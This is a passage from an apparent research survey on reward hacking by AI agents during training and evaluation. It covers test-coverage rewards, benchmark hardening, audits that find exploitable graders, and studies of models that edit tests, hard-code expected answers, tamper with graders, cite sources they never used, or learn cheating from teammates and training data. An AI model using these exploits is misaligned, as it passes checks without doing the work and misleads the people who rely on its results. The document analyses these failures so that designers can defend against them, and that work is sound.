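| Tests with a £50 item | Line and branch coverage | Mutants caught | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 10 and 40, checking only that an output exists | 100% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| Days 10 and 40, expecting £50 and £0 | 100% | 3 of 5 | 60% |
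| The same, plus day 30, expecting £50 | 100% | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| The same, plus day 31, expecting £0 | 100% | 5 of 5 | 100% |

These four sets of tests have the same coverage. The mutants serve the same purpose as the near-miss queries that Zhong, Yu and Klein used to choose their databases.

Mutation scores are calculated as if the existing program were correct. If the real function wrongly refused returns on day 30, a test that expected £0 on that day would raise the score by failing when a mutation fixed the bug. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examined tests selected for high coverage or high mutation scores on AI-written code. The tests often ran the faulty code without asserting the correct behaviour, so they detected few faults whichever criterion was used to select them.

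Coverage is also a weaker guide to mutation score in training than comparisons between models suggest. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) collected about 100,000 tests written by 11 language models. Models with higher average branch coverage also had higher average mutation scores, with a correlation of 0.82. Among tests by a single model, the correlation was usually below 0.2. The lower figure is more relevant to a reward because GRPO compares one model's attempts at the same task, but it is only a rough guide because the researchers compared samples of 100 methods.

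### Rewarding caught bugs instead of coverage

Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, trained models to write tests without giving coverage any weight. The main reward for a set of tests is

q = 0.2 × (share of tests that pass on the correct program) + 0.8 × (mutation score),

or 0 if the tests don't run. They argue that coverage is highly correlated with mutation score but weaker, and that rewarding it invites tests that run a line without checking the result. The low correlation within a single model casts doubt on the first argument, but it also makes coverage a worse substitute for caught bugs, so it supports the same decision.

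Two additions encourage short, effective sets of tests. A set earns a bonus only if no other attempt in its GRPO group has higher quality without using more tests, or fewer tests without lower quality. Each test also receives credit for the mutants it is the first to catch. Suppose three passing tests are the first to catch 40, 2 and 0 of 100 mutants. The average is 14, so training gives extra credit to the text of the first test and takes credit from the other two.

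The researchers tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,126 Python functions, counting at most five tests for each.

| Training | Mutation score | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 21.6% | 20.5% | 2.53 |
| GRPO with q alone | 18.9% | 31.0% | 28.7% | 3.43 |
| MIST-RL, an earlier method | 31.3% | 49.1% | 45.9% | 4.67 |
| Ockhamareto | 49.9% | 63.1% | 62.7% | 2.60 |

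Coverage nearly tripled although it wasn't rewarded, which makes sense because a test can't catch a bug in code it never runs. All three trained versions reward caught mutants and none rewards coverage, so the experiment doesn't show that leaving out coverage caused the improvement. The two additions explain the gain better, since removing either one lowered the mutation score to about 40%.

The improvement also extended beyond artificial bugs. Ockhamareto's tests caught 44.6% of the wrong answers people had submitted to competition problems, compared with 32.4% for MIST-RL. Mutation score is still a proxy, however. A test that failed any program whose text had been changed, regardless of what the program did, would get a perfect score. Running the tests on a second correct program, written differently, would reveal this flaw.

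### Paying more for the last branches

*CVeDRL* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept coverage in the reward when training a 0.6-billion-parameter model to write tests for choosing among candidate programs. In the first version of the reward, a test that crashed received −2, one that expected the wrong output received −1.5, and one that passed received its branch coverage, from 0 to 1. The model came to favour tests of ordinary inputs and neglected unusual cases.

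The researchers attributed this to the small reward left to gain once coverage was high. They replaced the coverage c with

r(c) = (e^(αc) − 1) / (e^α − 1),

where a larger α makes the curve steeper near full coverage. With α = 3, for example, raising coverage from 90% to 100% adds 0.27 instead of 0.10, while the first 50% earns only 0.18 instead of 0.50.

On MBPP+, a set of short programming problems, adding this curve raised branch coverage from 89.8% to 96.8%. The reason is unclear, because the published training settings list only two attempts per prompt. With two attempts, as with CodeGemma, the updates depend only on which attempt scores higher. The curve never changes which one does, so it should produce the same updates as the original reward. More attempts per prompt in that experiment or chance variation between training runs might explain the gain.

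Using the finished model's tests to choose among GPT-4o-mini's programs raised accuracy on MBPP+ from 71.3% to 76.9%. Tests by CodeRM, a model with 8 billion parameters, gave 75.2%. The experiment that isolated the curve didn't measure this kind of selection, so it can't show how much the curve contributed to the gain.

Adding the curve also reduced the average number of assertions (statements that check a result) from 3.75 to 3.08 on MBPP+. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model writes only as many as it needs for coverage because each extra assertion might fail. They present this as efficient, but the same incentive discourages useful checks. In the refund example, day 30 takes the same branch as day 10, so a test that already checks day 10 gains no branch coverage by checking day 30, however the reward is shaped. The researchers acknowledge that their tests don't reliably show whether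 a program is correct, and suggest adding mutation.

### Fuzzing

Coverage is closer to the real goal in fuzzing, which feeds a program many generated inputs to make it fail. A crash reveals a bug without any assertion. Code that never runs can't crash, so a fuzzer has to reach new code to find the bugs in it.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) describes two such systems. RLF looks for vulnerabilities in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and uses rewards for both finding vulnerabilities and covering code. CovRL-Fuzz tests JavaScript interpreters. It gives extra reward for reaching code that is rarely run and penalises invalid inputs, which an interpreter may reject before running most of its code.

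Even in fuzzing, coverage misses some bugs. A function that refunds twice the price doesn't crash, and a line that fails for one rare value can run many times without failing. Masud and colleagues recommend using the results of running the program as the main reward and adding coverage where exploration matters. They also advise against weighted sums in which a high proxy score can make up for a failed check.

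### Citing sources without using them

A research agent can search the web, open several documents and cite them all while answering from memory. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this "tool-call hacking" in *Proof-of-Use*. The agent earns reward for a correct format and a correct answer, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools returned. Rewarding citations alone would not prevent this, because the agent could cite any document it had retrieved.

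Their training method therefore tests whether the agent relies on its sources:

1. Each tool returns passages with identification numbers.
2. At the next step, the agent states whether the passages were helpful and which ones it used. It earns 1 if the statement is consistent and the numbers exist, and −1 otherwise.
3. If the agent said "helpful", the training program replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and measures how far the probability of saying "helpful" falls. If the agent said "not helpful", the program inserts a relevant-looking passage and measures how far that probability rises.
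4. An AI judge scores whether the cited passages support the final answer. As the agent improves, training gives more weight to whether the answer is correct.

If the probability of "helpful" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 after the replacement, the agent earns 0.7 for that step. An agent that would have called any passage helpful earns nothing, because its probability stays at 0.9. The main experiments tested only one step per trajectory to save computation.

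This test is stricter than counting citations, but it measures how the agent judges the passages, not the answer. An agent could learn to recognise relevant passages and still answer from memory. The inserted passage could also be false, so the test may reward the agent for trusting a passage merely because it is on topic.

The researchers compared their 7-billion-parameter agent with one that had the same tools but received only the usual rewards for format and correctness. According to an AI judge, the new agent was more accurate on all seven sets of questions, by 4.2 to 10.6 percentage points. By that measure, it also beat every other agent tested. By F1, which measures how closely answers match the reference answers, other agents did better on three of the seven sets. The new agent's training reward included an AI judge's score, so the F1 results are a useful check on the size of the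 improvement.

The evidence about reliance is less complete. The comparison agent made 94.6% of its tool calls to web search and only 3.2% to the tool for opening pages. This suggests poor use of the tools, but an agent can overuse search and still rely on what it finds. Ma and colleagues tested reliance more directly by replacing the text returned by a tool with the single word "content". In the published example, an agent trained with the usual rewards carried on as if it had found the information, while the new agent called the response unhelpful and tried another tool. They describe this contrast as consistent but report no rate of tool-call hacking for either agent.

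### Rewards for reaching new states

An exploration bonus rewards an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. A simple version gives 1/√N on the Nth visit to a state, so the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. These bonuses help when the task's own reward is so rare that an agent would hardly ever find it by chance.

The classic failure is the "noisy TV" problem. Suppose an agent is exploring a maze that contains a television showing random images. Every image counts as a new state, so the agent earns 1 at each step while it watches. The bonus for the corridors shrinks in the meantime, so the agent has no reason to leave. The retailer's database doesn't have this problem, because the agent runs out of new tables after twelve.

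*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory in Reinforcement Learning* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) studies frequent rewards for visits that teach the agent nothing. In the main game, an agent has 128 steps to cross a grid along an invisible path. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same, so the agent has to remember what it has learned. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1.

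The researchers trained five kinds of neural network with memory and added different rewards to the game. They also tried each version with E3B, a bonus for observations that are new within the current attempt.

| Added reward | Success without E3B | Success with E3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14–20% | 17–63% |
| 0.1 for progress along the path | 26–75% | 18–65% |
| About 0.0008 for re-entering known squares | 2–7% | 18–62% |
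| About −0.008 for each step off the path | 0% | 17–58% |

The reward for known squares was too small to change the best policy. An agent that collected it at every step would earn 0.1 in total, compared with 1 for reaching the goal. Success still fell sharply, probably because the agent could collect the small reward reliably but seldom reached the goal early in training. This resembles the SQLEnv agent that explored without answering.

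The researchers matched the frequency of the useful and useless rewards but not their size. A reward for progress was 128 times as large as one for a known square, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of usefulness. The comparison with no added reward is cleaner. In a second game, the useless reward had little effect on most networks, but three of the five were already at chance level without it.

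E3B, a reward for novelty, can also help. In this game, new squares reveal the path, but only an agent that remembers them can benefit. As the only added reward, E3B raised success for all five networks with memory, from 17% to 63% for the one that gained the most and from 14% to 17% for the one that gained the least. Success for a sixth network, which had no memory, fell from 6% to 0%.

The penalty in the last row of the table doesn't change the best policy, because an agent that knows the path never incurs it. But agents have to make mistakes to find the path, and without E3B all of them learned to stay on safe squares and never finish. Designers who want to discourage wasteful exploration could cause a similar problem if they penalized a database agent for each column it read before it had learned to answer questions.

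### When coverage tracks the goal

Coverage is most useful as a reward when reaching an item accomplishes most of the task and a separate signal shows whether reaching it was useful, as a crash does in fuzzing. The set of items must also be limited and relevant, like the tables needed to answer a question, which a designer can list. Random images don't meet this condition because there is no limit to how many new ones can appear.

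When the agent has to use the code, source or state it reaches, the designer can check whether it did by changing that item and seeing whether the outcome changes. Mutation testing does this for code, and replacing passages does it for sources. Altering York's return in the retailer's database similarly exposed the query that prints "Leeds".

These tests take longer than counting visits. Huang and colleagues had to prepare their mutants in advance to cut scoring time from about 110 seconds per attempt to about one. The results can also be misleading, because some changes make no difference even when the agent has used the item properly.

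Rewarding coverage only when the final result is correct, as *TRUST-SQL* does, helps if the agent can't choose how strict the final check is. *TRUST-SQL* uses the gold query to decide whether the answer is right. CVeDRL's model also has to pass a check before it gets any reward for coverage, but it writes that check itself and can make it easy to pass.

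## Changing the environment so that shortcuts fail

Suppose the retailer's agent has a shell as well as its query tool, and can open a file containing the gold query. The designer could delete the file, but the agent could still submit a query that just prints "Leeds". Testing the submitted query on a second, hidden database would defeat that trick, but it wouldn't stop the agent from altering the grader. Each measure counters only some of the exploit categories in the Reward Hacking Benchmark.

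| Measure | Exploits it counters | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Removing leaked answers | Leakage | The designer has to find every copy, and blocking the internet also blocks useful material |
| Limiting file access | Leakage, tampering | The agent may lose files that help it work, such as tests |
| Grading outside the agent's reach | Tampering, denial of evaluation | The grader needs its own protected environment |
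| Recomputing intermediate results | Sequence manipulation | Every step needs a result that the designer can calculate |
| Checking on hidden data | Special-casing | The agent gets less feedback |
| Penalising a known shortcut | Proxy gaming, mostly | The penalty also applies when the same action is right |

Answers can leak from places the designer doesn't control. NIST reports that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%, though part of that drop may come from losing legitimate material on the site. Blocking the network also doesn't stop local exploits. In SWE-Marathon, Desai and colleagues found that every exploit attempt took place entirely on the agent's own machine.

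Limiting file access blocks some of these shortcuts. In the hardened version of Thaman's benchmark, the agent sees only a read-only folder with the inputs for the current step, a folder for its output, and a scratch folder that the grader ignores. With the metadata folder gone, o3 did the log task honestly instead of copying the finished list.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how restricting access to tests affected agents built on models from 2025. They changed the tests of programming tasks to contradict the written specification, so an agent could pass only by exploiting the tests. Hiding the tests cut successful exploits to nearly zero but made agents worse at the original, unaltered tasks. Making the tests visible but read-only restored performance on those tasks. Read-only access was especially effective against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which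 mostly cheated by editing tests, but agents could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

Moving the grader elsewhere helps only if the grader also handles the agent's output safely. The main flaw BenchJack found in AgentBench, a broad test of agents, was a grader that directly interpreted or ran the agent's output. Wang and colleagues report that BenchJack could score on every task in the database section without solving any.

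### The hardening experiment

When Thaman combined four measures, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% in the standard environment to 0.8%. The share of tasks completed correctly barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The 6.5% rate is higher than the 4.6% average for the 13 models on standard tasks, perhaps because it includes chains or hard variants.

| Environment | Exploit rate | Reduction in percentage points |
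|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.5% | – |
| Randomised file names or codes that the agent has to carry from step to step | 5.2% | 1.3 |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% | 2.1 |
| Restricted file access | 4.1% | 2.4 |
| Protected grader with strict format checks | 3.8% | 2.7 |
| All four | 0.8% | 5.7 |

The four separate reductions add up to 8.5 points, although there were only 6.5 points to remove. They overlap because one exploit can depend on several weaknesses. If an agent reads the grader's metadata and uses it to fake an earlier result, either restricting file access or verifying the step would stop it, so the same run counts toward both reductions.

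If each measure cut the exploit rate by the same proportion in combination as it did alone, the four together would reduce it from 6.5% to about 1.3% (6.5% × 0.80 × 0.68 × 0.63 × 0.58). The actual rate was about half a point lower. Perhaps an agent that loses one shortcut sometimes takes another, which would make each measure look weaker when tested alone. But Thaman gives no confidence intervals for the separate measures, and the difference could be chance.

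The steady success rate suggests the agents rarely needed their exploits. If every exploit had produced a correct result the agent couldn't have reached honestly, success would have fallen by about 5.7 points instead of 0.4. Either the agents could do the work without exploits, as o3 could, or the final grader was already rejecting their forged results in the standard environment.

The 0.8% covers only exploits that Thaman already knew about. The defences target the categories that the benchmark detects, and the same kind of fixed rules counted exploits before and after hardening, so a new exploit could escape both the defences and the count. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns unless designers keep updating it as models improve. Part of the fall also comes from removing opportunities to cheat, since an agent cannot read a folder that no longer exists, even if it is still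 willing to cheat.

### Stopping the reward without stopping the attempt

In SWE-Marathon, published in June 2026, agents attempted exploits on 15 of the 20 tasks and submitted a bypass on 10 of them, but none of the 132 bypasses earned any reward.

Desai and colleagues built the defences in layers. Before release, they told agents to look for ways to pass without doing the work, then patched the 12 exploits they found. During scoring, programs check each submission for signs of exploits that suit the task, such as altered build tools or calls to a forbidden existing program. In the most sophisticated attempt, an agent asked to write a validator for a type of web code wrote one that looked genuine but relied on stored answers to the visible tests. The grader rebuilt its tests from the specification, so the stored answers no longer matched.

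The exploit attempts used between 0.05 and 0.45 times as many tokens as honest work on the same task. Suppose honest work succeeds 25% of the time, which is plausible here because no combination of agent and model passed more than 30% of its runs. An exploit that uses 5% as many tokens then offers the same expected reward per token if it works 1.25% of the time. One that uses 45% as many has to work about 11% of the time. Agents may not weigh their options like this, but an agent that doesn't know how good the defences are has little to lose by trying.

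Models facing the same defences also attempted bypasses at very different rates. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%.

Although none of the 132 bypasses succeeded, the true success rate could still be 2% or 3%. An exploit that fooled the grader and left no trace in the records audited by the AI judge would also look like an honest pass, so the researchers treat their rates as lower bounds.

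Giving exploits no reward is enough to keep a benchmark's scores valid. In training, it keeps exploits from being reinforced but may not discourage them. Suppose that, out of four attempts, three are honest failures and one is an exploit that the grader catches. All four score 0, so under GRPO the model learns nothing from them. If one of the honest attempts succeeds instead, the exploit gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as the two honest failures. To discourage exploits more than honest failures, the designer has to score them lower, which requires a detector that seldom flags honest work.

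Letting agents stop and ask for human help with a faulty task can reduce exploitation more directly. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents this option, GPT-5's exploit rate on one set of impossible tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option reduced performance on the original tasks relatively little, although on very hard ones it could also encourage agents to give up early.

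### Whether hidden checks encourage exploits

Hidden checks could backfire if agents exploit more when they can't verify their own work. Thaman's explanation for the jump in exploitation at the first uncheckable step implies that they do, but the jump rests on few exploited chains, and chain length alone could also explain it. The hardening experiment doesn't settle the question, because Thaman graded both environments on hidden data.

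In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests almost eliminated successful exploits. This is strong evidence that hidden tests keep exploits from being rewarded, but weak evidence about how often agents attempt them. An agent that can't see an altered test can't know which wrong output the test requires, so it would fail even if it tried to cheat.

Another comparison from the same study counts against the objection. Letting agents submit several times, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average exploit rate from 33% to 38%, so more information about the tests led to more exploitation. The same change also raised honest performance on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. However, the study measured exploitation on impossible tasks, where feedback could never help an agent pass honestly. On an ordinary task, the same feedback might make an exploit unnecessary.

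Hidden tests also don't stop agents from thinking about the grader. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes coding agents that reason about hidden tests and the submission process when choosing a final patch, as well as agents that tailor their code to visible tests. These are individual cases, so they don't show whether hidden or visible tests lead to more gaming.

A hidden test that doesn't influence the search can reveal overfitting, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid it. In *SpecBench*, held-out tests only measured the finished program. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between visible and held-out scores persisted through longer searches and sometimes grew. With Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points under all three search methods.

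Desai and colleagues compromise by giving most SWE-Marathon tasks visible tests that the agent can run freely and stricter hidden checks that decide the reward. They argue that hiding every test would force them to write overly specific instructions, because engineers normally rely on feedback as they work. This compromise seems best on current evidence. Hidden checks clearly keep many exploits from earning reward, and the only evidence that they provoke exploits is one small, ambiguous result. Keeping some tests visible also reduces the risk if hidden checks do provoke exploits.

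### A penalty for copying the input

Some shortcuts use the same action as honest work, so the designer can't remove them by limiting access. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dealt with one of these in *SAGE*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to rewrite search phrases so that a search system would find more relevant documents. The reward was NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as relevant documents move up the first ten results.

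The original phrases scored 0.663 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, and sensible rewrites often scored lower. When the researchers reproduced earlier training methods, the models learned to copy the input unchanged. An earlier prompt had told the model to keep the original if it found nothing better. The researchers replaced that instruction with one that encouraged rewriting, and subtracted a fixed penalty whenever the output was identical to the input.

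| Training | Retrieval score | Phrases changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows copying | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Prompt that encourages rewriting | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| The same prompt with a penalty of 0.02 | 0.692 | 99.8% |

The new prompt accounted for most of the improvement. Adding the penalty almost eliminated copying, but the retrieval score fell by 0.002. That drop is small enough to be noise, though the researchers suggest that the penalty forces changes to phrases that were already as good as possible. If the rewrites in a group retrieve only as well as the copy, their rewards differ from the copy's only by the penalty, and GRPO's normalisation magnifies that difference.

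The penalty is also easy to avoid because it applies only to identical text. Changing one unimportant word is enough, and doing so would still raise the share of phrases changed. A similar penalty in the retailer's database might apply to any query that reads no table. It would catch the query that prints "Leeds" until the agent learned to add a pointless read. A targeted penalty suits a shortcut that the designer can define exactly, and the designer has to check that the true goal improves as the number of penalised actions falls.

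### Searching for flaws before agents find them

BenchJack can test repairs as well as find flaws. After BenchJack audited the ten benchmarks, a coding agent patched them, and almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack searched again, it found that the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, two widely used tests of coding agents, remained highly exploitable.

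The benchmarks that stayed secure kept the agent well separated from the grader and scored the agent's output by fixed rules. Where the agent and grader shared an environment, a patch blocked one way to cheat but left others open. Wang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks need a redesign. On four better-designed benchmarks, they repeated the cycle of attack and repair three times. The share of exploitable tasks fell from nearly 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, which test web browsing and desktop computer use. The attacker and the repairer both ran on Claude Code, so a different attacker might find exploits that this one missed, even on the two benchmarks that reached zero.

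In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws one task at a time. They told agents to pass the checks on 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks without solving the tasks as intended. After more than 40,000 attempts and a second, more thorough round, they confirmed exploits on 331 tasks, or 18%. The share ranged from 13% to 24% across the benchmarks. As with BenchJack, these figures don't show how often agents would exploit the tasks unprompted.

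BenchJack could exploit nearly all of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, while Bercovich and colleagues confirmed exploits on only 14 of the 89 in version 2.0. BenchJack mostly attacked the system that runs and grades every task, so one flaw exposed them all. The exploits in *Terminal Wrench* target the tests written for individual tasks, so a designer who fixes the shared system still has to repair those tests separately.

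In 62% of the 3,632 successful exploits, the agent submitted something that passed the tests but contained no real logic. Only 15% involved reading the grader's code or the answers, although one exploit could fall into several categories. Stronger tests therefore matter more here than stricter file permissions, since better isolation would not prevent most of these exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since revised 28 of the 89 tasks after community review, but that some unknown flaws probably remain.

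### Certifying how an agent earned its reward

Most graders look at the end of a run, so they can miss a rule that the agent broke on the way. Ghosh (2026), in *Signed RL Environments*, published a method in November 2026 that computes the reward from a protected record of the whole run:

1. The agent can act only through channels that record its commands, its network requests and any opening of forbidden files.
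2. A separate program, which the agent can't reach, adds a digital signature to each entry, so later changes to the record are detectable.
3. After the run, a grader without network access reads the signed record and the final state. It gives each requirement a score of 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 only if every score is 1.
4. Anyone with the record can recompute the reward.

Before releasing a task, Ghosh also tests that the grader gives honest solutions a score of 1 and scripted cheats a score of 0. The three released tasks come with four honest solutions and 40 cheats, ranging from faked test runs to false reports.

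In one task, the agent has to replace a leaked credential without opening a file that holds other services' secrets. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 opened the file in 11 of 24 runs, usually while searching the whole project for leftover copies of the old credential, often as a final check. A grader that checked only the final state would have missed this. Opening the file looks more like carelessness than an attempt to gain reward, but training on such a grader would still have reinforced it. Adding a paragraph that restated the limit for this search reduced the count to 0 of 24.

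The signature certifies that the record is intact, but the grader may still check for the wrong things. If the retailer's agent printed "Leeds", a signed record would preserve the query, and a grader that compared only results would still give it full reward. The scripted cheats guard against this, but they cover only what someone has thought of. During development, one cheat hid a secret by writing it backwards and scored 1 until Ghosh extended the check. Some honest work also scored 0 at first.

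The method adds three containers (isolated environments) to each run and an extra exchange with the signing program to each action. Scoring needs no AI model. In 127 runs on eight hardened tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 took no shortcut that the graders rewarded, but only one of those tasks is public. Ghosh acknowledges that a model trained against these graders may find holes that did not show up in ordinary runs.

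## What task design leaves to the model's training

Hardening a task changes which exploits earn reward, but how often an agent tries them also depends on the model. In SWE-Marathon, for example, GPT-5.5 submitted bypasses far more often than Claude Opus 4.7.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) reversed that order in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small models that learned to exploit a test program, then made them "teammates" of models without this training. Each model without this training received ten passing programs that a teammate had written for other tasks, then wrote its own program for a new task. The table gives the share of these new programs that passed only because of an exploit.

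| Model | Teammate changes how the tests report failures | Teammate ends the tests early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues point out that a file that changes test reports looks like ordinary test code, which a programmer might reuse, while a command that ends the tests has no obvious place in a solution. In SWE-Marathon, agents had to devise the exploits themselves. Opus 4.7 may rarely invent exploits but readily reuse ones that look like accepted practice. Whatever the reason, a low exploit rate in one environment is weak evidence that the rate will be low in another.

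### Two DeepSeek models with the same base

Comparing models from different companies does little to explain where these tendencies come from, because the models differ in almost every way. Thaman therefore compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained DeepSeek-V3 mainly by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, but trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning without fine-tuning it this way first.

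V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%). R1-Zero's rate was 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%) and was above 12% in all four task families. These intervals correspond to about two exploited runs for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero, out of 275 each, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, as Thaman acknowledges, because everything after the shared stage differed. Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to exploit tasks, but V3 may also have learned not to by imitating good examples. A cleaner experiment would test one model before and after reinforcement learning, with no other training in between. The four pairs of models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested are closer to that experiment. Their exploit rates rose by far less than the 23-fold difference between the DeepSeek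 models, though the tasks were different.

Thaman finds that within each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the model that relies more on reinforcement learning for reasoning exploits more. The Anthropic pair is the least convincing evidence because Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never exploited a standard task, is also newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did. Anthropic may have got better at training models not to exploit. Thaman describes reinforcement learning as one part of Sonnet 4.5's broader training, which suggests that reinforcement learning need not produce a high exploit rate.

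### An exploit has to be tried before training can reinforce it

GRPO can only reinforce what a model does. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues more generally that exploration determines which behaviours the reward evaluates.

Suppose a model in training makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 questions. If it tries a certain exploit once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has about an 80% chance of trying it at least once. If it tries the exploit once in a million attempts, the chance is under 2%. One success can be enough for the model to start learning the exploit, because GRPO strongly reinforces an exploit that succeeds where the other attempts at the same question fail.

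In the first case, the model would by chance never encounter the exploit in about one training run in five, so a single clean run doesn't show that a task is safe to train on. The same kind of chance might also explain why CodeGemma learned to return broad answers and SQLCoder didn't.

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes an attempt to induce exploitation. The researchers wrote about 750 coding problems whose checkers had 26 kinds of flaw, and they hid hints about the flaws in the problem descriptions. They trained mainly Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tried many variations, such as giving the model feedback on a first attempt. The models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

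In one run, the gap between the flawed checker's score and a secure checker's score grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Much of the gap came from programs that were genuine attempts but had bugs the flawed checker missed.

The researchers then trained models directly on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. When it didn't, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's low rate of unprompted exploitation explains why Qwen models learned so slowly in reinforcement learning, but the study has no comparable reinforcement learning results for GPT-OSS.

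### Models that already know the exploit

Hu and colleagues produced much more exploitation by giving models the knowledge first. They used GRPO to train four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 hard programming problems. A program earned reward for passing a flawed test program. A separate, strict checker tested whether the program solved the problem but did not affect the reward.

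In the first version of the experiment, the prompt described three kinds of exploit, with wording that ranged from asking the model to use them to forbidding them. All four models learned to exploit the flawed tests. Their pass rate on those tests rose while their pass rate on the strict tests stayed near zero. Forbidding the exploits delayed and reduced exploitation but didn't prevent it.

These prohibitions described the exploits, so they also revealed to the models that the exploits existed. The second version avoided this problem. Before reinforcement learning, the models read synthetic documents about how the testing environment worked, and the later prompts didn't mention exploits. All four models still learned to exploit the tests, although one did so later and less often than the others.

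Hu and colleagues also made some teammates that had only read the documents and others that had only undergone reinforcement learning. Other models picked up almost no exploits from either kind, so both the knowledge and the reward seem to have been necessary.

These results are compatible with EleutherAI's, since its models also learned to exploit flaws when the prompt told them to look for them. But the studies used different models and flaws, and Hu and colleagues chose problems so hard that honest attempts seldom received any reward, which is when GRPO reinforces an exploit most strongly. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference comes from prior knowledge. A task designer has little control over that knowledge, because models can learn how common testing tools work from ordinary documentation.

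### A few examples of cheating in the training data

Models can also learn exploits from examples that nobody meant to include. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a game in which the model has to combine several given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model writes the expression in one file but can also edit the file containing the test, so it can pass by changing either the problem or the test.

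The researchers first trained eight models on the game by reinforcement learning alone. Six got better at the game and two learned to cheat.

They then added a stage before reinforcement learning, in which the models imitated about 15,600 solutions by o4-mini, a 2025 model. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as is common practice, and about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Reinforcement learning then made several of the models that had not cheated before start cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of problems.

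When the researchers removed the cheating examples (fewer than 200) and repeated the reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly ever cheated and solved about 78% of the problems honestly. The game, the reward and the loophole were the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the model had seen before reinforcement learning began.

Some models were harder to influence. Llama 3.1 8B never learned to cheat, and two smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers used 2,000 examples each time, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. Three models with about 3 billion parameters each all learned to cheat, and they learned sooner when more of the examples showed it.

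The examples also seem to have taught a particular method. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered cheating by itself, instead changed the target to a number it could reach.

The models then cheated more often on HumanEval too, a standard set of coding problems. The researchers showed them up to three tests for each problem. Among the programs that passed these tests, an AI judge flagged 3% as exploits for the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 38% after both stages of training. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share rose from 4% to 41%. The models mostly used a different exploit here, writing the expected answers into their programs.

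Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit tests. When the researchers penalised cheating during the number game, the cheating rate on HumanEval fell from 38% to as little as 15%. The penalised model had practised the same game, so the result favours this conclusion over the possibility that so much practice on one game made the models worse at programming, so they fell back on stored answers. The exact rates are less certain, because the judge's agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

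### Exploits in very simple worlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, looked for exploitation in much simpler tasks. They turned the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid games from 2017, into text for language models. Each game has a visible score, which the agent receives, and a hidden score, which measures what the designer wanted.

In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a circuit and earns reward for stepping on arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, began repeatedly stepping on and off one arrow. It noted in its reasoning that it was going back and forth, but continued. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps in the same game.

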